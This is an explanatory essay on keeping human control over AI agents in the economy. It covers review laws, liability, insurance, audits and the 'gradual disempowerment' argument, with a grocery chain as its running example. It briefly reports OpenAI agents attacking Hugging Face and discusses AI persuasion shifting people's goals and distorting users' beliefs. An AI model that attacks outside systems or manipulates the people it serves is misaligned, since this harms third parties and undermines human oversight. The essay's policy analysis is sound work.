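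In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and other Google DeepMind researchers propose keeping some agent markets partly separate from the rest of the economy. They classify agent markets by whether someone designed them deliberately and by how easily money and effects pass between them and the wider economy. By default, they expect agent markets to emerge unplanned and to be very open to the wider economy. A designed market could serve a public purpose, such as distributing a scarce resource fairly, and could give each user's agent the same starting budget so that richer users do not always outbid poorer ones.

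A trial must have real consequences to be informative. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, placed groups of six agents in simulated worlds where they needed energy to keep operating and could earn it by working. Deleting the instruction to survive changed little. But when energy no longer affected what the agents could do, transfers between them fell from 41 to 1, while competition for work continued. A trial food market that used play money could therefore miss the behaviour its designers most wanted to see. They might instead let the four chains' agents buy real vegetables for ten stores each, with a weekly spending limit and people ready to place the orders if the market has to close.

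## Legal duties, liability and outside audit

Competition law and trading halts limit what firms do together, while other laws govern the decisions of a single firm. Some of these laws require a person to take part in a decision. Others let the firm automate whatever it likes but make it pay for the harm. Neither kind requires a person at the grocery chain to approve an order for lettuce. But if the chain's software scored the managers of its 200 stores and recommended firing the ten with the most waste, several laws would require the chain to involve a person.

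### Laws that require a person

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A firm may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

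A firm cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require the reviewer to consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, in a case about drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud and removed from its app. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what knowledge or qualifications they had.

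When one company calculates a score and another acts on it, it is harder to say which of them made the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, gave a woman a poor score, and a lender refused her a loan. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and argued that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that otherwise she might get no explanation at all, because SCHUFA would not owe her one and the lender would not know how the score was calculated.

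In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court based its ruling on who had real authority rather than on the lender's formal authority. It did not specify how closely a lender must follow a score for the ruling to apply. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. The analysts in Anthropic's farming trial chose the agent's option 86% of the time, and it isn't clear whether that would be enough. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a firm could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it.

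Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, including those that firms use to hire or fire staff, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, reverse its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, though evidence that even fresh reviewers miss errors suggests awareness may not be enough. The firm using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not require a person to approve each decision, so supervision can satisfy it.

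These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the use of software to assess a person's traits or behaviour. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can issue regulations on what counts.

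The Act also relaxes the previous rule. A firm may generally automate even a serious decision completely, unless it uses sensitive data such as health records. It must tell the person affected, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they ask. Because a human reviews the case only if someone complains, the rule gives little protection against mistakes that people cannot easily spot, such as those in Robodebt.

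California's new law bars employers from using automated systems to break labour or civil rights laws, to infer an employee's race or other protected status, or to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it. It requires human review only for discipline and dismissal. According to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer "shall not rely solely" on an automated system for either. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision, using the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews. If the person cannot do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employer must give the employee written notice, and the employee can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used. In a legal case, if there is proof that the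 employer used such a system, the employer must show that it followed these rules or did not primarily rely on the system. The law firm CDF Labor Law, in *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), advises employers to use trained reviewers and document each review.

An earlier version of the bill would have required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation", according to an analysis from the California Legislature. The final law allows corroboration from the same data that the software used. If the grocery chain's software attributes waste from a broken chiller to a manager's performance, a reviewer who looks only at the waste figures will corroborate the mistake. Legislators also removed independent contractors from the bill and cut a clause that would have let workers sue for damages.

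The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper investigation took 20 hours at $30 an hour, it would cost $600, so the penalty alone would not justify the investigation. But the state can also seek court orders, punitive damages and legal fees, and CDF Labor Law lists reinstatement among the remedies.

To fire a store manager on the software's recommendation, the chain would need the following under each law.

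| Law | What the chain would need | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A reviewer who considers all the relevant data and can change the decision, or an exception with its safeguards | In force since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Software that people can override and stop, and trained staff with the authority to do so | Applies to employment systems from 2 December 2027 |
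| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | A person who has a real influence on the decision, or notice and human intervention on request | In force since February 2026 |
| California SB 947 | A person who corroborates the recommendation, and a written notice | Signed, and applies from 1 July 2027 |

The dismissal could meet these requirements and still be unlawful on other grounds. In Britain, for example, the manager could challenge it as unfair under employment law.

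### Laws that charge for the result

Other laws let a firm choose who or what does the work, but make someone pay when the work causes harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

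The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link once the person shows that it is likely. Manufacturers are also responsible for defects that arise later from updates under their control.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. If a faulty update to the ordering software led a store in the EU to sell spoiled yoghurt, a customer who fell ill might have a claim against the developer. The chain could not use the directive to recover $500,000 it had spent on unwanted pumpkins and would have to rely on its contract with the developer.

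Agency law normally binds a business to what its human agents agree to within their authority, and an employer usually pays for harm that employees negligently cause at work. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be an agent under this law. Courts have generally treated such software as a tool whose purchases and statements count as those of the business using it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most US states have adopted, two programs can form a binding contract even if nobody reviewed it.

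A business may find such contracts hard to escape. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, caused programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and in 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal found that the reversal breached its contract with the trader who had profited. The court considered what the trader's programmer had known, and found that he was unaware of any mistake by the other side. By similar reasoning, a farm whose software accepts the grocery chain's order for ten times the usual number of pumpkins might be entitled to payment.

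Liability in negligence depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, incorrect information that travellers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada suggested, in the tribunal's words, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". The British Columbia tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02 in damages, interest and fees.

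The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The small sum at stake may explain why few such cases arise. If a hundred customers each lost C$650 and only five made a claim, the airline would pay for 5% of the harm.

### When review pays for itself

Liability raises the share of harm that a firm bears, which can make checking its agents' work worthwhile. Suppose careful human review costs a firm $2 million a year and prevents $5 million of harm, a net gain to society of $3 million. A firm that bears 30% of the harm saves only $1.5 million by reviewing, so it drops the review, leaving itself $0.5 million better off and everyone else $3.5 million worse off. A firm that bears 50% saves $2.5 million and keeps the review. The break-even share is 40%, which is the $2 million cost of review divided by the $5 million of harm it prevents.

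In theory, negligence law could raise the share to 100%. Under a test that the US judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a firm is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm the precaution could be expected to prevent. Review costs $2 million and prevents $5 million of harm, so a firm that dropped it would owe the full $5 million. But many victims never sue, or cannot trace the harm to the firm. If only 30% of the harm leads to damages, the firm again pays $1.5 million. Courts would have to increase each award by a third for the firm to break even on review.

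The same arithmetic shows how liability differs from a requirement to use a person. Here are three options with invented costs, in millions of dollars a year.

| Option | Cost | Harm prevented | Net gain to a firm bearing 30% | Net gain to a firm bearing 50% | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token approval | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.17 | −0.15 | −0.1 |
| Careful human review | 2.0 | 5.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
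| Automated check | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

If a law requires a person but nobody tests what that person does, token approval is the cheapest way to comply. Liability gives the firm no reason to choose token approval. In this example, both firms would choose the automated check, which also does the most good. With less favourable figures, a firm might choose a cheap check that misses most of the harm to other people.

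A firm with $1 million in assets can lose at most $1 million to liability claims, however much harm it causes. Compensation also does not give a dismissed worker an explanation, or a chance to correct a false record before losing the job. This is a good reason to require human review of dismissals even if paying compensation would be cheaper.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, find a similar problem among companies that supply AI agents. In their model, suppliers invest too little in safety because some of the harm falls on online platforms and third parties. They propose requiring platforms to admit a user's agent if it meets verifiable standards, such as keeping auditable records, and allowing them to refuse one that doesn't. A supplier that fell short would lose access without anyone having to sue. Zhang and Xu's simulations illustrate the mechanism but do not estimate how well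 it would work in practice.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance can weaken or strengthen the incentive to review. If a policy covers all the firm's liability for a fixed premium, the firm has no financial reason to keep reviewing. But if the firm is liable for half the harm, careful review saves the insurer $2.5 million in claims. The insurer could cut the premium by $2.25 million in return for the review, leaving each side $250,000 better off. This works only if the insurer can tell careful review from token approval.

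Catalini and colleagues expect this kind of risk-bearing to become a business of its own, in which companies sell AI-produced results and promise to pay if the results are wrong.

Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so a firm's general liability policy may no longer cover what its AI agents do. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that insurers worried that one fault in a widely used model could lead to thousands of claims at once. Insurers can cover unrelated accidents by spreading the risk across many customers, which doesn't work when the same fault affects them all.

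Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In May 2025 the *Financial Times* described a policy from the start-up Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays for losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did at the start. It might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. On similar terms, the grocery chain's usual ten bad orders a day would probably not be covered, but a rise to 100 might be. To make a claim, the chain would need a record of its normal error rate, which its random checks could supply.

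### Overseers who take the blame

Requiring a human operator can also give a firm someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that an operator can absorb blame, protecting a technological system and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what happened. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

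One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which automation had given them little chance to practise. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argued that blaming them hid the role of the system's design and the training it required.

A later case shows how hard it can be to divide blame between a company and the person it employs to supervise a machine. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and US accident investigators named her distraction as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber for inadequate safety procedures and for failing to guard against drivers' predictable tendency to stop paying attention when automation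 usually works. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Rules that make the organisation pay avoid much of this problem. Under the Product Liability Directive, the developer pays even if no one shows which employee was careless. Air Canada paid for what its chatbot told a customer, and California's penalty falls on the employer instead of the reviewer. The AI Act goes further by requiring firms to give overseers training and authority, although a firm could still give them too little time.

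Fault-based rules make it easier to blame the overseer. If she was negligent, her employer will usually have to pay, but she could still face criminal charges or dismissal. The grocery chain could reduce this risk by recording what each reviewer could see, how long she had and what she could stop. If a reviewer had 14 seconds and could not see the chiller temperature, the record would show that she could not have caught the cream order.

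### Letting an outsider look

An outside auditor can find problems before anyone has a reason to sue. Illinois has the first US AI law to require such audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The audit requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, they must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the Act.

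California enacted two AI laws in September 2026. SB 813 requires the state to set standards by 2028 for "independent verification organizations" that assess the risks of AI. Nobody has to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and requires those who offer or conduct audits to register, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reports that the registry has standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

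Later that month, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to "self-police", and Forbes reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court.

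| Scheme | What the auditor can see | What follows from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents | The developer publishes a redacted report, and the Attorney General may sue over violations |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Whatever the client agrees to show, as SB 813 gives no right of access | No automatic penalty, though an audit may matter in a lawsuit over harm |
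| White House accord | Whatever the company agrees to show | No legal penalty under the accord |

Illinois auditors have the strongest access, but developers can make them read documents on site and forbid them to take notes. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. An official who suspects that the redactions hide a serious problem may therefore have to start an investigation.

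The auditor cannot stop a developer from releasing a model. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For any developer required to have an audit, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, and bad publicity might cost more.

The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to US securities law, because the Illinois law requires companies to disclose information without letting the state decide which models are good or bad. The audit tests whether the developer kept its promises, so a developer that promises little can pass more easily than one with an ambitious plan. Outsiders can still read the published plan and see how little the developer promised.

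In California, a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm must treat an audit done to the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive. A firm can use an audit as evidence that it took care, but the audit does not make it immune from liability. The news service MLex (2026) describes the two California laws as a first step towards future audit requirements. Until audits are required, firms that expect bad results can avoid them. The White House accord has a similar weakness, though the Federal Trade Commission might treat a company's false claim of compliance as deception, as it has with false claims about voluntary privacy schemes.

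Auditors may also depend on the companies they examine. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 of free computing credits for the work, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney. METR used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack, so the two might share blind spots. Developers still choose and pay their auditors, although Illinois bans the two from having a financial interest in each other, and both Illinois and California forbid fees that depend on the result.

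An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it matters how auditors are chosen and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied factories that had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. None of the three American schemes assigns auditors at random or pays them from a common fund.

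The grocery chain will learn little about its own orders from any of these audits. Illinois defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The chain could hire its own auditor under California's standards, and ask its software vendor for access to records and a promise to cover losses from faults. It could let its insurer choose the auditor to avoid a lenient one, since the insurer would have to pay for problems the auditor missed.

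## Keeping the power to change the goals

Liability, audits and required reviewers depend on someone being able to change the rules when they stop working. Voters can elect a new legislature, and shareholders can replace the grocery chain's board. These are forms of explicit control, which works through votes, orders and ownership. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people also rely on implicit control, which they have because institutions need their work, taxes and consent. If machines supply the work and the revenue, implicit control weakens even if every machine obeys its owner.

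When 60 buyers placed the chain's orders, for example, they could have stopped deliveries by going on strike. Managers had to consider that when they set a new margin target, although no company rule required it. Once agents placed the orders, a strike would have cost the chain almost nothing, so the buyers lost this influence without anyone deciding to take it away.

### How people could lose control of machines that obey

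In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because firms need their work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this arrangement would break down if AI became cheaper than human workers in nearly every job. Unless governments redistributed income on a very large scale, households would have less to spend, and firms would have less reason to serve them. AI systems would also choose more of the investments, suppliers and products.

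Firms have several reasons to rely less on people. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business to a faster rival. Copying an AI system costs only the price of the computing power, whereas a new expert takes years to train. Employers must follow minimum-wage and safety laws for people but not for software. And once a job seems likely to disappear, few people will train for it, which makes it more likely to disappear.

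Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome in which people stay rich but influence a shrinking share of economic decisions. They also describe a severe one in which machines outbid people for land and energy, so people struggle to afford necessities even as the economy booms. Rising wages now would not rule out the severe outcome, because in a simplified model in the paper, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

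Governments depend on people too. They need taxes, which gives them a reason to educate workers, and they need soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce all these needs. A state could tax the output of machines, keep order with automated surveillance and weapons, and use software to draft and interpret laws that few citizens could follow. Elections might continue while politicians followed AI advisers on more and more decisions.

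The usual remedy for lost wages is to tax the machines and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for their income just as it stopped needing them. The paper concludes that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

The argument is mostly theoretical, because no state or economy has ever run without people. The closest real cases are governments that depend on oil revenue and shareholders who own firms without managing them.

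### Governments that live from oil

Political scientists call a government a rentier state if it gets much of its income from foreigners, usually by selling them oil, instead of taxing its own people. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, giving each a democracy score from 0 to 10. After allowing for income, earlier scores and several other differences, he found that states that relied more on oil exports were less democratic five years later. A state as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria lost about 1.5 points.

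Exports of food and other crops did not have this effect. That fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to private sellers. Ross also tried to find out how oil produces this effect. The effect shrank by 17% when he accounted for government revenue from personal and corporate taxes, and by 7% when he accounted for government spending. Ross considered this a crude test, but it suggests that a government's freedom from taxing its people explains only part of the effect. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces.

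Oil states may differ from other states in lasting ways that Ross could not measure. Researchers can remove such differences with a fixed-effects model, which compares each country with itself over time. Ross reported in a footnote that oil was no longer statistically significant when he used such a model. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used this approach with data going back to 1800 and found no evidence that oil holds back democracy. They also examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Only eight tended to become less democratic as their resource wealth rose.

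In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reran the analysis with the same data and fixed effects, but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or demanded better contracts. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, authoritarian countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without much oil did so more than twice as often as those with it.

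The estimated effect is modest and depends on when the change is assumed to begin. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change began in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it began in 1984.

Researchers still disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect, and *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* criticises the revenue data behind much of this research. A review by Ross (2015) found robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments last longer. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, also see substantial evidence for this but no consensus that a general "curse" exists.

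The evidence that oil destroys existing democracies is much weaker. Andersen and Ross note that other studies found no average effect on them. In Ross's earlier model, a large oil discovery did much more harm in a poor country than in a rich one. Masi and colleagues (2024) found that income from oil and similar resources weakens a state's ability to collect taxes, but not where political institutions restrain the executive. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll conclude that Guyana's huge oil discovery has not fundamentally transformed its politics.

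An established democracy that began to fund itself by taxing machines would therefore have a fair chance of surviving, especially if its courts and legislature were already strong. An authoritarian government with the same income would probably be harder to remove. But oil income replaces only people's taxes, and Kuwait still needs people to work as police officers and clerks. The oil studies therefore cannot show what happens when a government can replace those workers too.

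The finding about the 1970s also suggests watching who gets the profits from AI. If they go to a foreign vendor, a government may still have to tax its own citizens, though it will have less to tax.

### Shareholders who own firms but do not run them

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest American companies outside finance. They classified 44% of the companies, which held 58% of the group's wealth, as controlled by managers. Shareholders could still elect the directors, but ownership was so scattered that managers could choose the candidates and collect enough votes by mail to elect them.

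Suppose a shareholder owns 0.01% of a company worth $10 billion. Investigating the managers would cost her $50,000 and lead to changes that add $100 million to the company's value. Her share of the gain would be only $10,000, so she does nothing, and other shareholders with similarly small stakes do the same. An owner with 5% would gain $5 million and so would have good reason to investigate.

Lawmakers and investors spent the next ninety years trying to solve this problem. US laws of 1933 and 1934 made companies publish audited accounts and let the SEC regulate how managers collect shareholders' votes. Corporate raiders later bought neglected companies and replaced their managers. Boards paid executives in shares, which gave the executives a reason to care about the share price and sometimes, as at Enron, to inflate it. Large investment funds now hold enough stock to make a campaign against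 management worthwhile. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a fund with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, persuaded bigger funds to help it elect three directors against management's wishes.

Shareholders did not fare badly after losing day-to-day control. *The Literature of Economics* (Stigler and Friedland, 1983) examined companies from Berle and Means's era and found no clear sign that manager control had reduced profits. Scattered ownership also isn't inevitable. *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1999) found that in most countries a family or the state controlled most large companies.

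So owners can do little of the work and still get most of what they want. But the remedies relied on courts, regulators and rival managers who could take over. An executive who steals can also go to prison. The grocery chain's shareholders could fire the managers and cancel the contract with the agents' vendor, but they would need someone else who could run the stores.

### Whether votes, property and law are enough

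*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay presented as rough notes, argues that obedient AI would leave some people firmly in charge. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition among millions of copies may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems. If wages stay higher, people can tax them and share out the money. Owners and political leaders could also ask truthful AI advisers to warn them before they lose control. The essay guesses that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power in a small elite or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

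David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, responded to this kind of objection in an interview with Rob Wiblin. He said that English aristocrats had the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but most of the new wealth went to others, and that kings who once held absolute power became figureheads. Duvenaud admitted that he had no decisive account of how people would lose even a small share of the machines' income. In his examples, people lost power to other people, who had labour and taxes to bargain with.

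Retired people may be a better comparison. They do little paid work, yet in many democracies they vote in large numbers and have protected their pensions well. But the workers who pay for those pensions have a reason to be generous that doesn't apply to machines, because they expect to retire one day.

Another response in the essay is that a gradual problem leaves time to react, with better evidence and help from AI. This assumes that people can still change course, but even when AI systems obey every order, giving a different order can become too difficult. As the grocery chain's buyers leave, its managers find it harder each year to switch off the agents. *Gradual disempowerment*, published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes the same problem on a larger scale. In its examples, a company's board overrules its AI's strategy and the share price plunges because the AI had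 the better plan, and officials find that they don't understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), doubt that people will leave the work of steering. They expect AI to spread over decades, because organisations and laws change slowly, and controlling AI to become a growing part of human jobs. Institutions would then still need people, and implicit control would survive in a new form. This assumes that machines do not become much better and cheaper supervisors of other machines.

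In *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"*, Francois (2019) makes the opposite assumption, that machines will do everything better than people, but still expects people to have work. He imagines a society that tells its machines in 2035 to maximise human welfare. By 2050 people have come to care much more about other mammals, but the machines have spent 15 years inventing and producing for the old goal. People must find out what the machines are doing, explain it to voters, and agree on a new goal. Francois argues that people cannot hand this work to the machines, because the machines still follow the goal that people want to reconsider.

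Francois gives a good reason for a society to employ people this way, but the owners of the machines may not pay for it. He warns that an elite could exclude everyone else for a long time, as Soviet rulers did even without intelligent robots.

### Whose goals survive

The question of whether "people" stay in control is therefore too broad. The grocery chain's owners, managers, workers and local voters want different things, and automation can shift power from some of them to others.

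| Change | Owners | Managers | Workers | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents replace the buyers and obey the managers | Higher profits | More control over buying | Lose wages and the power to strike | Little change at first, though wages bring in less tax |
| Managers approve whatever the agents propose | Do well if the agents' goals match theirs | Keep their titles but decide little | Have nobody to bargain with | Find it harder to learn who made a decision |
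| A majority owner directs the agents herself | She gains control, while small shareholders may lose it | Lose their jobs | Depend on one person | May face an owner with more money for lobbying |
| The state takes over the chain and pays everyone a dividend | Lose their property | Answer to officials | Get income without bargaining power | Gain control if elections still work |

Francois recommends something close to the table's last row once machines do all the inventing. He argues that taking the machines into public ownership would then not slow future growth, because there would be no need to reward human inventors. But investors who expect this may build fewer machines beforehand. And voters would gain control only if officials still answered to them, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt would happen.

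People who live on public payments may also turn against one another. Duvenaud points out that if total payments are fixed, more for one person means less for another, so each has a reason to argue that other people's ways of life deserve less support. Whoever divides the money then has to judge how people should live. Duvenaud also fears that a government facing millions of unemployed people with time to protest would restrict protest.

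### When the machines' advice changes the goal

People may keep the right to set goals while machines influence which goals they choose. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. If a grocery agent argued for a higher margin target, it could probably out-argue most managers who opposed it.

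A manager who changes her mind because of accurate sales figures is learning something. Persuasion becomes a problem when her conclusion depends on which side the agent happened to take, as it did for the analysts in Anthropic's farming trial.

Some people give up their judgement without much persuasion. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, used AI to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, leave them with value judgements that were not really their own, or lead them to act against their values. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had severe potential to do this, but the rate was higher for personal matters such as relationships. Users rated conversations with such potential more favourably than others. The study measured potential rather than confirmed harm and covered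 one company's product. But if users like being told what to think, a vendor that trains its models on user ratings could make the problem worse.

Duvenaud expects politicians to become "passthroughs" for AI advice. He thinks this could improve government in the short run, because a politician with good AI advisers may represent voters better. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and suggests giving everyone an AI that speaks for their political interests. That would help only if people could tell whether their AI was representing them faithfully or just flattering them.

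The grocery managers can take a simpler precaution. Before they read the agents' proposal for next year's target, they could talk to store staff and shoppers and write down what they want the target to protect. They could then check whether their views changed after they read the proposal.

### When rivals cut people out first

Keeping people involved costs money. Suppose the grocery chain employs 42 reviewers at $30 an hour, which costs about $10,000 a day. If its profit without them is $70,000 a day, their wages take up about a seventh of it. A rival that drops its reviewers can cut prices or open more stores.

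The damage depends on how much faster the rival then grows. Suppose two chains start at the same size. If the careful one grows 5% a year and the other 6%, the careful chain still has 44% of their combined sales after 25 years. If the other grows 15% a year, the careful chain's share falls to 9%. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms and countries that hold back will eventually give way to those that do not, but they do not estimate how big the advantage of not holding back is. If it is small, customer loyalty or a modest subsidy could keep the reviewers employed.

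A rule that applies to all the chains removes the disadvantage, as long as inspectors enforce it and foreign rivals cannot avoid it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a rule sacrifices, the greater the incentive to get around it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more optimistic about the companies and governments at the frontier, because there are few of them, they deal with each other repeatedly, and none of their leaders wants to lose control.

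AI developers' behaviour in 2026 gives some support to both sides. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had loosened its safety restrictions to avoid slowing its development. The company had dropped a pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators regardless of what its rivals did.

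Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. But Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own over safety and security concerns. The Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. He and China's leader, Xi Jinping, had just agreed to hold further talks on the subject.

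The companies moved fastest on letting evaluators work on site, which burdens them little. Slowing down could lose them customers, and rivals that agree to slow down together might also break competition law unless the government approves. Even a successful agreement among frontier developers would not stop grocers from dismissing their buyers, because the models already on sale can place orders.

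### Institutions that could preserve the power to change goals

**Broad ownership of capital** would give more people an income that doesn't depend on wages. According to the Federal Reserve, the poorer half of US households owns about 2.5% of household wealth. Suppose wages make up 60 of every 100 dollars of national income, and the poorer half gets a quarter of the wages and 2.5% of the rest, for a total of 15 + 1 = 16 dollars. If wages disappeared, the economy would have to grow to 6.4 times its size for a 2.5% share to provide the same 16 dollars. If the poorer half owned 16% of the capital instead, it could keep its income without any growth.

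Owning shares does not guarantee a say in what firms do. Most people hold shares through funds, whose managers usually cast the votes. In *The Specter of the Giant Three*, Bebchuk and Hirst (2019) estimated that three fund companies cast about a quarter of the votes at large US companies. Some funds now let investors choose a voting policy, which helps those who do so. People can also sell their shares when they need money, so widely spread ownership may become concentrated.

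**Public funds** can prevent that, because citizens cannot sell their stake. Norway has saved much of its oil income in a fund worth roughly $2 trillion and aims to spend about 3% of it a year, or some $10,700 per person. A US fund that paid as much per person would need about $120 trillion, well above the value of all listed American companies. Norway also taxes its people heavily, so its government still depends on them.

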